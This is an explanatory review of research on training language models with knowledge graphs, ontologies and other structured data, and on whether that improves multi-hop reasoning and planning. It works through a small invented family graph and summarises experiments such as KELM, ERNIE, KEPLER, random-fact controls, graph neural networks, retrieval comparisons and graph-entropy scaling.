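# Does training on knowledge graphs, ontologies and other structured data improve planning and reasoning in language models?

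## What structured knowledge is and how a model can be trained on it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. For instance, the link "capital of" connects Santiago to Chile. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) trace the term "knowledge graph" to at least 1972 and its current use to 2012, when Google announced its own graph. Volunteers maintain large public graphs such as Wikidata, and companies keep private ones for search, shopping and finance.

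Researchers train language models on such graphs partly because a graph may hold facts that a model lacks. A graph also records how facts connect, so a short program can turn it into thousands of questions with known answers and a chosen difficulty. Researchers hope that a model trained on these linked facts will also reason and plan better on other tasks. They have the same hope for other structured data, such as class hierarchies, logical rules and formal puzzles that contain no facts. Scores often rise after such training, but it is harder to find out why, because a training set built from a graph differs from ordinary text in several ways at once.

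### A family of six

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, in that order. For example, six triples can describe a small invented family and one friend.

| Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Anton | father of | Boris |
| Boris | father of | Clara |
| Felix | father of | Dora |
| Dora | mother of | Clara |
| Clara | friend of | Emil |
| Emil | lives in | Porto |

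A path is a chain of triples in which each triple starts at the entity where the previous one ended. Each triple in the path is one hop, so a path from Boris through Clara and Emil to Porto has three hops.

To make a two-hop question, a program picks a path of two triples and hides the entity in the middle, called the bridge entity. The triple about Clara and Emil gives "Who is Clara's friend?", and the triple about Emil and Porto gives "Where does Emil live?" Replacing "Emil" with "Clara's friend" in the second question gives "Where does Clara's friend live?" The answer is Porto, and Emil is the bridge entity. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) build questions from Wikidata this way and use a language model to phrase them. They choose paths that lead to a unique answer and require each fact to come from a different document, so that no single page contains all the facts. Answering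 such questions takes multi-hop reasoning, which means combining two or more facts that no one text states together.

### Rules and ontologies

No triple in the table mentions a grandfather. A rule can supply one:

$$(x,\ \text{father of},\ y) \wedge (y,\ \text{father of},\ z) \Rightarrow (x,\ \text{grandfather of},\ z)$$

With Anton, Boris and Clara in the three places, the rule yields (Anton, grandfather of, Clara). Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, call a triple "deducible" if it follows from a rule and "atomic" if it doesn't. They train a model on part of a graph and test it on deducible triples they held back. This requires more of a model than answering "Where does Clara's friend live?", which names both relations the model needs. "Who is Clara's grandfather?" doesn't name the relations needed to answer it, so the model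 must have learned what makes someone a grandfather.

Felix is also Clara's grandfather, through Dora, but the rule above doesn't cover him. An ontology, which is a formal statement of what kinds of things exist in a domain, how the kinds are ordered, and which rules hold between them, can cover both men. An ontology for this family could place "father of" and "mother of" under a broader relation, "parent of", and state that the father of a parent is a grandfather. Four "parent of" triples and two "grandfather of" triples then follow, so the graph grows from six triples to twelve without anyone adding a fact by hand. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) treats an ontology as a logical theory that makes these inferences possible. A graph together with everything that follows from it is called the graph's deductive closure.

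A missing entry is harder to interpret. The table lists no friend for Boris. Under the closed-world assumption, he therefore has none, but under the open-world assumption, which the widely used Web Ontology Language adopts, he may have one that isn't listed. The difference matters because real graphs have large gaps. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) reports that 75% of the people in the public graph Freebase have no recorded nationality and that 60% of those in DBpedia have no recorded birthplace. A program that builds questions from such a graph can mark a true answer wrong because nobody entered the fact.

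### Combining facts and planning actions

A model can answer a multi-hop question, such as "Where does Clara's friend live?", in two ways. It can write out the intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. Here, the trace would say that Clara's friend is Emil and that Emil lives in Porto. Once the model has written "Emil", it only has to answer the one-hop question of where Emil lives. Alternatively, it can use implicit reasoning, combining the facts inside the network and answering "Porto" immediately.

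Implicit reasoning is more fragile than written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out several steps, describes experiments in which early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it. If the network identifies Emil too late, too few layers remain to look up where Emil lives. The fixed number of layers also limits how many steps the model can carry out implicitly, whereas a written trace lets it run the whole network again for every word it adds. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), small models were trained on invented biographies until they answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly. Without written steps, they still scored close to zero on questions that joined just two of those facts.

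Planning, by contrast, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) gives the example of a grid where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Picking up the key changes what the agent can do next, whereas reading that Emil is Clara's friend doesn't change where Emil lives, and a reader could look up those two facts in either order. A graph can contain the triple (key, opens, door), but this omits that the agent must be holding the key and that the door stays open afterwards, both of which a planner must track. Better scores on multi-hop questions are therefore weak evidence of better planning. Finding a route through a fixed graph falls between multi-hop question answering and planning, because it requires searching for a sequence of moves but no move changes the graph.

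### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Wang and colleagues make the triple itself the text. For a graph of $N$ triples, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log P_\theta(h_i, r_i, t_i),$$

where $h_i$, $r_i$ and $t_i$ are the head, relation and tail of triple $i$. The loss is small when the model gives the true triples a high probability. The triples may appear as ordinary sentences, or as random numbers that stand for the entities and relations, which removes any hint that a name might carry.

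Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. The answer to the question about Clara's friend might be just "Porto" or a full written trace. Either way, someone or something has to supply it.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model writes its own, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Graphs suit this well, because the path that produced a question also fixes its answer. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and these receive scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training pushes the model toward it or away from it, is

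$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Clara's friend four times and gives the right answer, "Porto", once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the basic version, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so the advantages don't show which step went wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step. The full method limits how much a single update can change the model and can add a penalty for moving away from a reference copy.

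The comparison within the group replaces a second network that older methods train to estimate how good an answer is, but it needs many answers per question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. *RePO* (2025) points out that if all answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Graphs are useful here because the number of hops can be used to adjust difficulty. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) generate questions about invented people that take from one to nine hops, so that a weak model can already answer some and a better one still has something to learn.

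### Training on a graph and looking facts up in it

Training changes the model's parameters, and the graph is then not needed when the model is used. The alternative is retrieval, in which a program searches the graph for each question and puts the relevant triples into the prompt. The parameters stay the same, and a correction to the graph takes effect immediately.

Many systems do both, and their headline scores mix the two effects. *KG-TRACES* (2025) trains a model to predict which relations lead to an answer, then uses those predictions to fetch paths from the graph. On WebQSP, a set of questions about Freebase, the trained model's first answer was right 87.1% of the time with access to the graph and 76.6% without it. A version that was not trained to predict relations scored 76.2% without the graph. So on this test, learning to predict relations helped almost entirely by improving lookup.

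Training can also aim to teach a model to use facts in its prompt. Kabra and colleagues put every article about an invented world in the prompt during both training and testing. Their models therefore don't need to memorise facts such as who someone's friends are, and instead practise finding and combining them.

### Four possible sources of a gain

When a model improves after training on data from a graph, the data may have supplied new facts, explanations written by a stronger model, practice with the task's format, or relational structure. Only the last benefit depends on the data being organized as a graph. A separate comparison can isolate the effect of each.

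A model that has read that Emil lives in Porto will do better on questions about Emil without reasoning any better. Training on a fictional world and testing on the real one rules out such gains, because the invented facts the model memorised can't help it on the test. Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to testing. They write two sets of documents from one graph, one with real names and one with invented names, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent while every link stays in place. The score on the real version minus the score on the invented version measures how much the model relies on what it had already learned. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which trains search agents in fictional worlds, finds that real training data still works better where memorised knowledge helps, so a fictional training set can understate how much a real graph would help.

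Many projects give a graph path to a stronger model, the teacher, and train a smaller model on the reasoning it writes out. Any improvement may come from imitating the teacher rather than from the graph. One could test this by having the same teacher explain the same number of questions without seeing the graph. Researchers more often remove the teacher's explanations, which only measures how much the explanations help overall. *KG-TRACES* beat a rebuilt version of an earlier system, RoG, by 6.8 percentage points on WebQSP, and by 3.6 when it trained without the teacher's text. The explanations therefore added about three points, but it is unknown how many of those the teacher could have provided without the graph.

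Practice with a test's format can raise scores substantially. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models and found that, with equal compute, those trained after November 2023 scored 19 points higher than older ones on a test of school mathematics. The difference vanished after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice problems. In reinforcement learning, a simple check is to train with a format-only reward, given whenever the model lays out its answer correctly, even if the answer is wrong. Kabra and colleagues ran this check, and one of their four models improved a great deal with this reward. Because the check covers only layout, controlling for familiarity with the type of question requires giving every model in the comparison the same amount of practice at the task.

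Two comparisons test different things about relational structure. The first uses a shuffled graph, which keeps the entities, the relations and the number of triples but reassigns who is linked to whom. Anton might become the father of Clara, Boris of Dora, and Felix of Boris. If a model gains as much from the shuffled family as from the true one, the true links did not cause the gain. Syed ran this control on the key-and-door grid, with small game-playing networks and a graph that ruled out pointless actions. On a measure of learning speed, the agents scored 0.39 without a graph, 0.69 with the correct one and 0.34 with a shuffled one. Results for language models have been less encouraging. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) reports that random facts often did about as well as matching ones in older systems that add graph facts to a model. A shuffled graph still contains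 paths, so a model could practise chaining on it just as well. The control therefore shows whether the particular links matter, but it cannot rule out a benefit from following links in general.

The other comparison presents the same facts in plain text, which keeps every link and changes only the notation. Karmim and colleagues gave their models two-hop facts either as triples or as English sentences. On new two-hop questions about people who had appeared in such facts, the models scored 0.71 when given triples and 0.54 when given sentences. With a second network design, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.77 for triples and 0.69 for sentences. The notation may not matter for storing facts. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) compares rigid templates with natural prose on a set of 120 entities and finds no detectable difference in how much the models retained.

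## Adding knowledge-graph facts to a model

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried three main ways of giving a language model the facts in a knowledge graph. They trained a model on triples written out as text, merged a list of numbers for each entity into the model's representation of words, or trained a language model jointly with a second network that runs on the graph. Most of these models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with a little over 100 million parameters, or of T5, with up to 11 billion. They learned by filling in blanks in a text, whereas current chatbots learn by predicting the next word. These systems are now outdated, but researchers also tested them with random facts and invented graphs, and the results are still evidence on whether a graph's contents cause the gains.

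### Writing triples as text

For a small graph like Clara's family, a program can write sentences from templates such as "X is the father of Y". Wikidata has about 1,500 relations, so Agarwal, Ge and colleagues trained a T5 model to write the sentences instead (*Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, 2020). For training examples, they searched the opening section of each entity's Wikipedia page for sentences that mention the tail of one of that entity's triples. They assumed that such a sentence also expresses the relation.

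A model trained only on these examples added false facts. Given the birth and death dates of the wrestler Neff Maiava, it added that he was an Albanian actor, because Wikipedia usually puts an occupation next to such dates. A short second round of training on a smaller, cleaner dataset reduced these errors. The program then grouped up to five triples with the same head entity, and the model wrote one sentence per group. The resulting corpus, KELM, expresses about 45 million triples in 18 million sentences.

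Agarwal and colleagues tested KELM with REALM, a model that searches a collection of documents before it answers. Adding KELM to a Wikipedia-only collection raised REALM's score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 38.8% to 41.5%. On a fill-in-the-blank test about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, the score rose from 67.4% to 80.3%. REALM could look up KELM's sentences while answering, so the gains don't show that it had learned the facts. Adding the facts to Wikipedia as raw triples instead of sentences raised the second score less, to 76.3%. When the graph's facts replaced Wikipedia, triples and sentences did equally well.

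KELM leaves out facts that follow only from combining triples with different head entities, which matters for multi-hop reasoning. For example, the triples about Clara's friend and Emil's home never appear in the same sentence, and KELM doesn't include the fact that Clara's friend lives in Porto. Agarwal and colleagues give the same kind of example, in which two "child" triples together imply a grandchild that KELM never mentions.

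*SKILL* (Moiseev, Dong and colleagues, 2022) trained T5 directly on triples, without rewriting them as sentences. For example, given "Emil, lives in" and a blank, the model has to produce "Porto". The researchers hid the head or the tail but never the relation, and they mixed in an equal amount of web text so that the model would keep its command of ordinary language. They then fine-tuned the model on each test's practice questions and had it answer the test without any documents. For comparison, they trained one copy of T5 on KELM sentences with the same facts and another on the web text alone.

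On a test named WikiHop, the largest model scored 24.8% before any extra training, 27.7% after training on triples, 26.3% after KELM sentences and 22.2% after web text alone. Almost half of the gap between triples and web text therefore arose because the extra web text made the model worse. WikiHop's questions come from Wikidata triples, and a single triple can answer most of them, although the test's name suggests that they take several steps. The researchers found no significant improvement on the full versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whose questions do not come from Wikidata.

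A smaller experiment tested knowing facts separately from combining them. Moiseev and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter T5 model on a graph of 134,741 film facts for about 380 passes. They then tested it on MetaQA, a set of questions built from the same graph that require following one, two or three links, or "hops", between facts.

| MetaQA questions | Untouched T5 | More web text | Web text and film triples |
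|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 24.5% | 23.5% | 71.5% |
| Two hops | 32.7% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Three hops | 42.3% | 39.7% | 43.4% |

The model's score on single-fact questions almost tripled, but its score on questions that combine facts rose by only about one point. With 71.5% on single facts, it would have scored about 51% on two-hop questions if it had chained its facts perfectly and its errors on the two facts were independent. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because MetaQA has well over 100,000 training questions each for two and three hops, according to *KITLM* (2023). The unmodified model also did better on three-hop questions than on one-hop questions, which suggests that much of the multi-hop score came from guessing likely answers.

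Karmim and colleagues later found the same pattern with invented biographies. Moiseev and colleagues suspected that a model doesn't learn how a graph's facts connect from isolated triples, and proposed including more of the graph's structure in the training data.

### Merging entity vectors with word vectors

A neural network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Methods that predate these language models do the same for a graph. One of them, TransE, learns a vector for every entity and every relation, so that adding the relation's vector to the head's vector lands close to the tail's:

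$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{Emil}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{lives in}} \approx \mathbf{v}_{\text{Porto}}$$

Clara's vector plus the vector for "friend of" is close to Emil's, so adding the vector for "lives in" should give a point near Porto's. The vectors therefore carry some information about chains of facts, although the errors add up with each added relation.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, gave such vectors for about 5 million Wikidata entities to BERT. A separate program finds names in a sentence and matches them to entities. The network's first six layers process only the words. In each of the next six, the network combines the word vector $\mathbf{w}$ of a name with its entity vector $\mathbf{e}$:

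$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(W_w \mathbf{w} + W_e \mathbf{e} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $W_w$, $W_e$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The network then computes a new word vector and a new entity vector from $\mathbf{h}$, so each reflects the other. To make the network use the entities, the researchers hid 15% of the matches between names and entities during pretraining and replaced another 5% with wrong ones. The network had to pick the right entity. ERNIE receives entity vectors but no relation vectors, so it gets the positions of Clara and Porto without the steps between them.

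The researchers expected the added facts to help by supplying background knowledge about single entities. For example, someone who reads that Bob Dylan wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" and *Chronicles* needs to know that the first is a song and the second a book to tell that he is a songwriter and an author. ERNIE scored higher than BERT on tasks of this kind, measured by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. On Open Entity, where the task is to identify the type of a named thing, F1 rose from 73.6 to 75.6. On two tests of identifying how two things in a sentence are related, it rose from 84.9 to 88.3 (FewRel) and from 66.0 to 68.0 (TACRED). ERNIE did about as well as BERT on general language tests, and no test required it to combine facts.

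ERNIE depends on the program that matches names to entities, and it has no vector for an entity that is missing from its list. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, avoided both problems by having the language model compute each entity's vector from the opening of its Wikipedia page. For a triple with vectors $\mathbf{h}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{t}$, they measured the distance $d = \lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert$. They also replaced the head or tail with a random entity to make a false triple, with distance $d'$, and minimised

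$$-\log \sigma(\gamma - d) - \log \sigma(d' - \gamma),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the true triple's distance is well below the threshold $\gamma$ and the false one's is well above it. KEPLER trains on this loss and on ordinary fill-in-the-blank text at the same time. With the graph loss alone, its TACRED score fell from 72.0 to 62.0.

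The KEPLER experiments included a control that ERNIE's lacked, a copy of RoBERTa trained further on the same text but without the graph. KEPLER scored 72.0 on TACRED and 76.2 on Open Entity, while the control scored 70.2 and 74.3. The original RoBERTa, with no further training, scored 70.7 and 75.4, so KEPLER's advantage over it was about one point. The same experiments tested a version of ERNIE rebuilt on RoBERTa. It scored 70.7 on TACRED, the same as RoBERTa alone, and half a point less than RoBERTa on Open Entity. ERNIE's gains over BERT on these two tests therefore disappeared once the underlying model had learned more from text.

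KEPLER's clearest success was predicting missing links for entities absent from its training graph. It ranked the right entity in its top ten 71.9% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the RoBERTa control. Learning from some links thus helped it predict others. However, each prediction involved only one link, and the entity's description, which KEPLER read, may have stated the fact outright.

*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) writes facts into the sentence instead of using entity vectors. "Clara visited Emil yesterday" would become "Clara friend of Emil visited Emil lives in Porto yesterday". To keep the insertions from obscuring the original sentence, K-BERT numbers the original words as if nothing had been inserted, and it lets the inserted words influence only the name they belong to. Without that restriction, K-BERT did worse than plain BERT on a test of legal questions. K-BERT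 also adds only facts one hop away, so if a sentence mentions only Clara, it adds that she is Emil's friend but not where Emil lives.

K-BERT uses a knowledge graph during fine-tuning and inference, but not in pretraining. Adding the graph made no difference to judging whether a review was positive, and it added about one point on questions about finance and law. On finding medical terms in patient records, the score rose from 92.5 to 94.2 with a medical graph, 93.8 with a general encyclopedia graph, and 93.3 with a graph of ordinary Chinese word meanings. The word-meaning graph has little connection to medicine but produced about half of the medical graph's gain, which raises the question of whether the facts matter at all.

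### Replacing the facts with random ones

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* answers this by giving the systems the wrong facts. The researchers took ERNIE, K-BERT and three similar systems (KnowBert, LUKE and the biomedical KeBioLM) and fine-tuned two versions of each. One version received facts that matched the names in each sentence, as the system's designers intended. The other received facts drawn at random from the same source, during both fine-tuning and testing. In some cases, they also replaced the facts with random numbers. They ran every version five times and covered 12 datasets. The table shows a selection of the results, using accuracy for KnowBert and F1 for the other systems.

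| System and task | No added facts | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, TACRED | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | |
| LUKE, reading comprehension | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | |
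| KnowBert, word senses | | 69.53 | 69.25 | |

Models given matched facts almost always scored within one point of models given random facts, and sometimes scored lower. Models given noise did about as well as either. Replacing a trained ERNIE's matched facts with random ones at test time left more than 99.6% of its answers on TACRED unchanged, so the model was barely using the facts.

FewRel is the exception, with a gap of more than two points. The researchers suspect that the answer leaks into the input, because TransE makes the tail's vector minus the head's vector approximately equal to the relation's vector, and the relation is what the model has to predict on FewRel. But ERNIE's designers removed the facts behind the FewRel questions before training the entity vectors, which should have prevented such a leak.

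Adding random facts or noise still worked better than adding nothing on most of these tasks. The researchers hypothesise that any disturbance of the input makes it harder for a model to memorise its training examples, which can help it on new ones. Consistent with this, matched facts, random facts and noise all narrowed the gap between ERNIE's loss on training examples and its loss on new ones. If they are right, this effect is a fifth possible source of gains, besides the four described earlier.

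These results have two limits. First, the researchers changed the facts only during fine-tuning and testing, after ERNIE had been pretrained with the correct ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pretraining with those facts helped, though KEPLER's gain of about a point over RoBERTa suggests that it can. Second, the tasks mostly involved finding names, sorting them into types and identifying relations within a sentence. A model can often do these from the sentence alone, and rarely needs to chain facts. Results could differ on tasks whose answers depend on the added facts.

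The proposed fix is to add fewer, simpler facts. When the researchers attached more triples to each name, the advantage of matched facts over random ones tended to shrink, so they suspected that irrelevant facts were obscuring useful ones. They replaced the detailed facts with one short triple per entity, giving its type and a broader concept. For the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the triple is (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal). The concepts come from WordNet, a dictionary-like graph of about 117,000 concepts, whereas Wikidata has more than 80 million entities.

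With these concepts, matched facts beat random ones by 3.9 points on FewRel and 5.5 on TACRED, although the random version's TACRED score varied widely between runs. On Open Entity, the gap was only 0.4. The repair made the correctness of the facts matter more but hardly raised the best scores. On FewRel, matched concepts reached 87.3, slightly less than ERNIE with its original facts. The gap between matched and random concepts was wider there because random concepts did more harm than random entity vectors had. With the concepts in its prompts, ChatGPT answered 46 of 50 questions correctly instead of 44, too small a difference to mean much.

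### Training a text model together with a graph network

A graph neural network seems better suited to multi-hop questions, because its design follows links. Every entity in the graph has a vector, and in each round the network updates that vector using messages from the entity's neighbours:

$$\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell+1)} = f\Big(\sum_{s} \alpha_{st}\, \mathbf{m}_{st}\Big) + \mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of entity $t$ after $\ell$ rounds, $\mathbf{m}_{st}$ is the message from $s$ to $t$, which depends on the relation between them, and $\alpha_{st}$ is the weight the network gives that message. The sum covers $t$ and its neighbours, and $f$ is a small learned network. If messages can travel along links in both directions, information about Porto reaches Emil after one round and Clara after two.

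Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, combined such a network with a language model to answer multiple-choice questions. For each possible answer, a program finds the concepts mentioned in the question and the answer, then collects everything on short paths between them in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. The language model scores each concept's relevance, and the program keeps the best 200. It then adds a node that represents the question and answer together and links it to the concepts they mention, so that information can pass between the text and the graph. After several rounds of messages between linked nodes, a final layer scores the answer using the outputs of the language model and the graph network. Both are trained together.

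QA-GNN beat language models fine-tuned without a graph by 4.7% and the best earlier graph-based system by 2.3%. On questions containing a negation, it beat the language models by 4.6%, whereas earlier graph-based systems had gained only 0.6%. DRAGON (2022) moved the joint training of the text and graph networks into pretraining and let the two networks update each other.

The best sign that the graph network helped with multi-step questions comes from a side experiment in which Yasunaga and colleagues trained QA-GNN on logical queries to a graph, such as "Who are the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup?" QA-GNN ranked a right answer in its top three 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a language model alone. The language model had no access to the graph, so the difference reflects both the benefit of having the graph's facts and the benefit of following its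 links.

It is doubtful that such networks follow links when answering everyday questions. *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) analysed the graph modules of the leading systems and found that a very simple counting module could outperform all of them on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two of the three tests that QA-GNN had used. Counting may be enough on these tests because right answers tend to have more links to the concepts in the question than wrong ones. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a system has followed a chain of facts.

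In *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, Wold, Simon and colleagues (2024) designed a test that models can't solve by counting or from prior knowledge. They generated graphs of an invented university and asked yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a certain professor teaches a course that a certain student takes. For every form of question, the answer was yes as often as no, so a model given only the text could do no better than chance. A model given only the graph scored about 50%. They then trained models that joined BERT to a graph network in four ways, including simplified versions of the designs behind QA-GNN and DRAGON.

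| Way of joining text and graph | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, joined at the end | 98.2% | 83.1% | 67.9% |
| Entities start from BERT's vectors | 92.5% | 84.9% | 69.3% |
| Text passes information to the graph (as in QA-GNN) | 91.8% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| Text and graph pass information both ways (as in DRAGON) | 92.4% | 73.7% | 63.2% |

All four designs did well on two-hop questions but lost most of their advantage over guessing by four hops, and the more elaborate designs did no better than the simple ones. The models also had trouble with chains unlike those in training. Models trained on two- and three-hop questions scored between 59% and 62% on four-hop questions. When the training data left out certain sequences of relations, so that a model had seen each relation but never in that order, scores on two-hop questions fell to between 54% and 64%.

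Wold and colleagues conclude that the models learned each sequence of relations as a separate pattern. A model that has learned "friend of, then lives in" can answer where Clara's friend lives, but it has to learn "father of, then lives in" from scratch. There are many more possible sequences at four hops than at two, so each has fewer training examples, which would explain the falling scores. The models always had access to the relevant graph, so missing facts can't be the cause. The researchers used simplified designs and only 10,000 training questions per experiment, and larger models trained on more questions might do better.

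### Training facts in or looking them up

If a system can look facts up in a graph, the model may not need to be trained on them at all. For recent models, the closest comparisons of training and lookup use ordinary prose instead of triples. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) collected Wikipedia passages about US events from August to November 2023, after their models' training data ended. They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about the passages with GPT-4's help, then either trained each model further on the passages or let it look up relevant ones for each question.

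| Model | Untouched | Trained on passages | Trained on ten paraphrases each | Lookup only | Paraphrases and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Lookup worked much better than training, and training the model first made lookup slightly less effective. Training on many wordings of a fact helped much more than training on one. Raw triples may therefore be less effective as training data, because they always state a fact the same way. However, the comparison favors lookup, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the collection, so some passage always contained the answer.

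Lookup is less reliable when a question describes things indirectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, gathered 12,290 recent facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column and wrote several kinds of question about each. Some combine the new fact with something the model should already know. One describes an American hip-hop artist born in 1977, without naming Kanye West, and asks for the song whose chorus he first wrote from a woman's point of view. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, answered 1.0% of such questions correctly from memory and 21.0% when it could read three retrieved articles. On direct questions about the new facts, lookup raised its score from 1.9% to 25.9%. But on questions about things the model already knew, the retrieved articles lowered its score from 58.5% to 40.9%.

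When the same researchers trained the facts into models instead, models that predict the next word, as Llama does, recalled them with 23% lower accuracy than much smaller models that fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The researchers attribute this to how little context a next-word model has when it learns a fact. In "Emil lives in Porto", it has to predict "lives" from "Emil" alone, whereas a model that fills in blanks can also use "Porto". SKILL, ERNIE, KEPLER and K-BERT all used models that fill in blanks, so even their success at storing single facts may not carry over to current chatbots trained in the same way.

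## What a model infers when it is trained on nothing but a graph

The models in the last section were trained on large amounts of ordinary text before they were trained on a graph, and nobody knows which facts or combinations of facts that text contained. Other researchers avoid this problem by training a network from scratch on only the facts in a graph, usually an invented one, and questions about them, so they have a complete record of the training data. Most of these models are small, with around 100 million parameters, and they have to answer without written steps, so the experiments test implicit reasoning.

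### Predicting missing links

Wang, Tan and colleagues distinguish atomic triples from deducible ones. They trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on triples alone, holding back some triples and turning 1,000 of those into multiple-choice questions. For example, a model would see "Anton, grandfather of" and have to pick Clara from ten entities, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

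The first experiment used FB15K-237, a sample of Freebase with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. Each triple appeared in three forms: a sentence written by GPT-4, a sentence built from a template, and three random numbers. Larger models always fit the training triples better, but loss on the held-out triples fell and then rose as models grew, forming a U-shaped curve. The curve was clear with random numbers but noisy with sentences.

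The U shape appears only after long training, when the larger models start to overfit, memorising the training triples at the expense of general patterns. If each model stops at its best point, large models do as well as medium-sized ones, but no better. Each graph therefore has a smallest model that does as well as any larger one, and the researchers call its size the optimal model size. In the later experiments, 10,000 training steps took a model through a graph of 100,000 triples about 100 times. Most text is repeated far less in ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show that larger chatbots reason worse.

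To find out what determines the optimal size, the researchers created their own graphs. A program generated random rules, each deriving one relation from a chain of two to four others. An everyday example of such a rule is that two "father of" links in a row imply "grandfather of". The program then added entities one at a time, favouring links to entities that already had many, and regularly filled in triples that the rules implied. Every held-out triple followed from triples in the training set.

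Raising the share of deducible triples in the training set improved accuracy at first, then made little difference. More relation types improved accuracy and increased the optimal model size. More entities also increased the optimal size, but generally lowered accuracy. The number of rules affected accuracy but hardly changed the optimal size.

These accuracy scores measure reasoning imperfectly because the nine wrong options are random entities. A model that has learned only that people live in places can rule out every option that isn't a place, without applying any rule about chains of links.

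### How large a model a graph needs

The researchers summarise a graph's complexity in one number, the graph search entropy. Imagine wandering from entity to entity along the links, in whichever way makes the route hardest to predict. Recording each step takes some number of bits for the next entity and some for the relation that led there. The graph search entropy is this number of bits multiplied by the number of entities $N_e$:

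$$H(G) = N_e\,(\log_2 \lambda + H^r), \qquad H^r = -\sum_i \rho_i \sum_r S_{ir} \log_2 S_{ir}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which entities link to which, and is roughly the number of ways the route can continue at each step. $\rho_i$ is the share of time the route spends at entity $i$, and $S_{ir}$ is the probability of leaving $i$ by relation $r$.

For example, a graph might have 125,000 entities, each with 16 incoming and 16 outgoing links, where an entity's outgoing links all have different relations. Choosing among 16 equally likely entities takes 4 bits, and choosing among 16 relations takes another 4, for a total of 8 bits per entity and one million bits for the graph.

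Across the invented graphs, the optimal model size grew by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of entropy, so each parameter supports about 0.008 bits. The optimal size for a graph of one million bits is therefore about 125 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A straight line fitted to the invented graphs accounts for 85% of the variation in optimal size. FB15K-237 also fell close to the line, although the researchers hadn't included it in the fit. The researchers also prove that the optimal size is proportional to the entropy under certain assumptions, including that names carry no information. With meaningful names, a smaller model should be enough.

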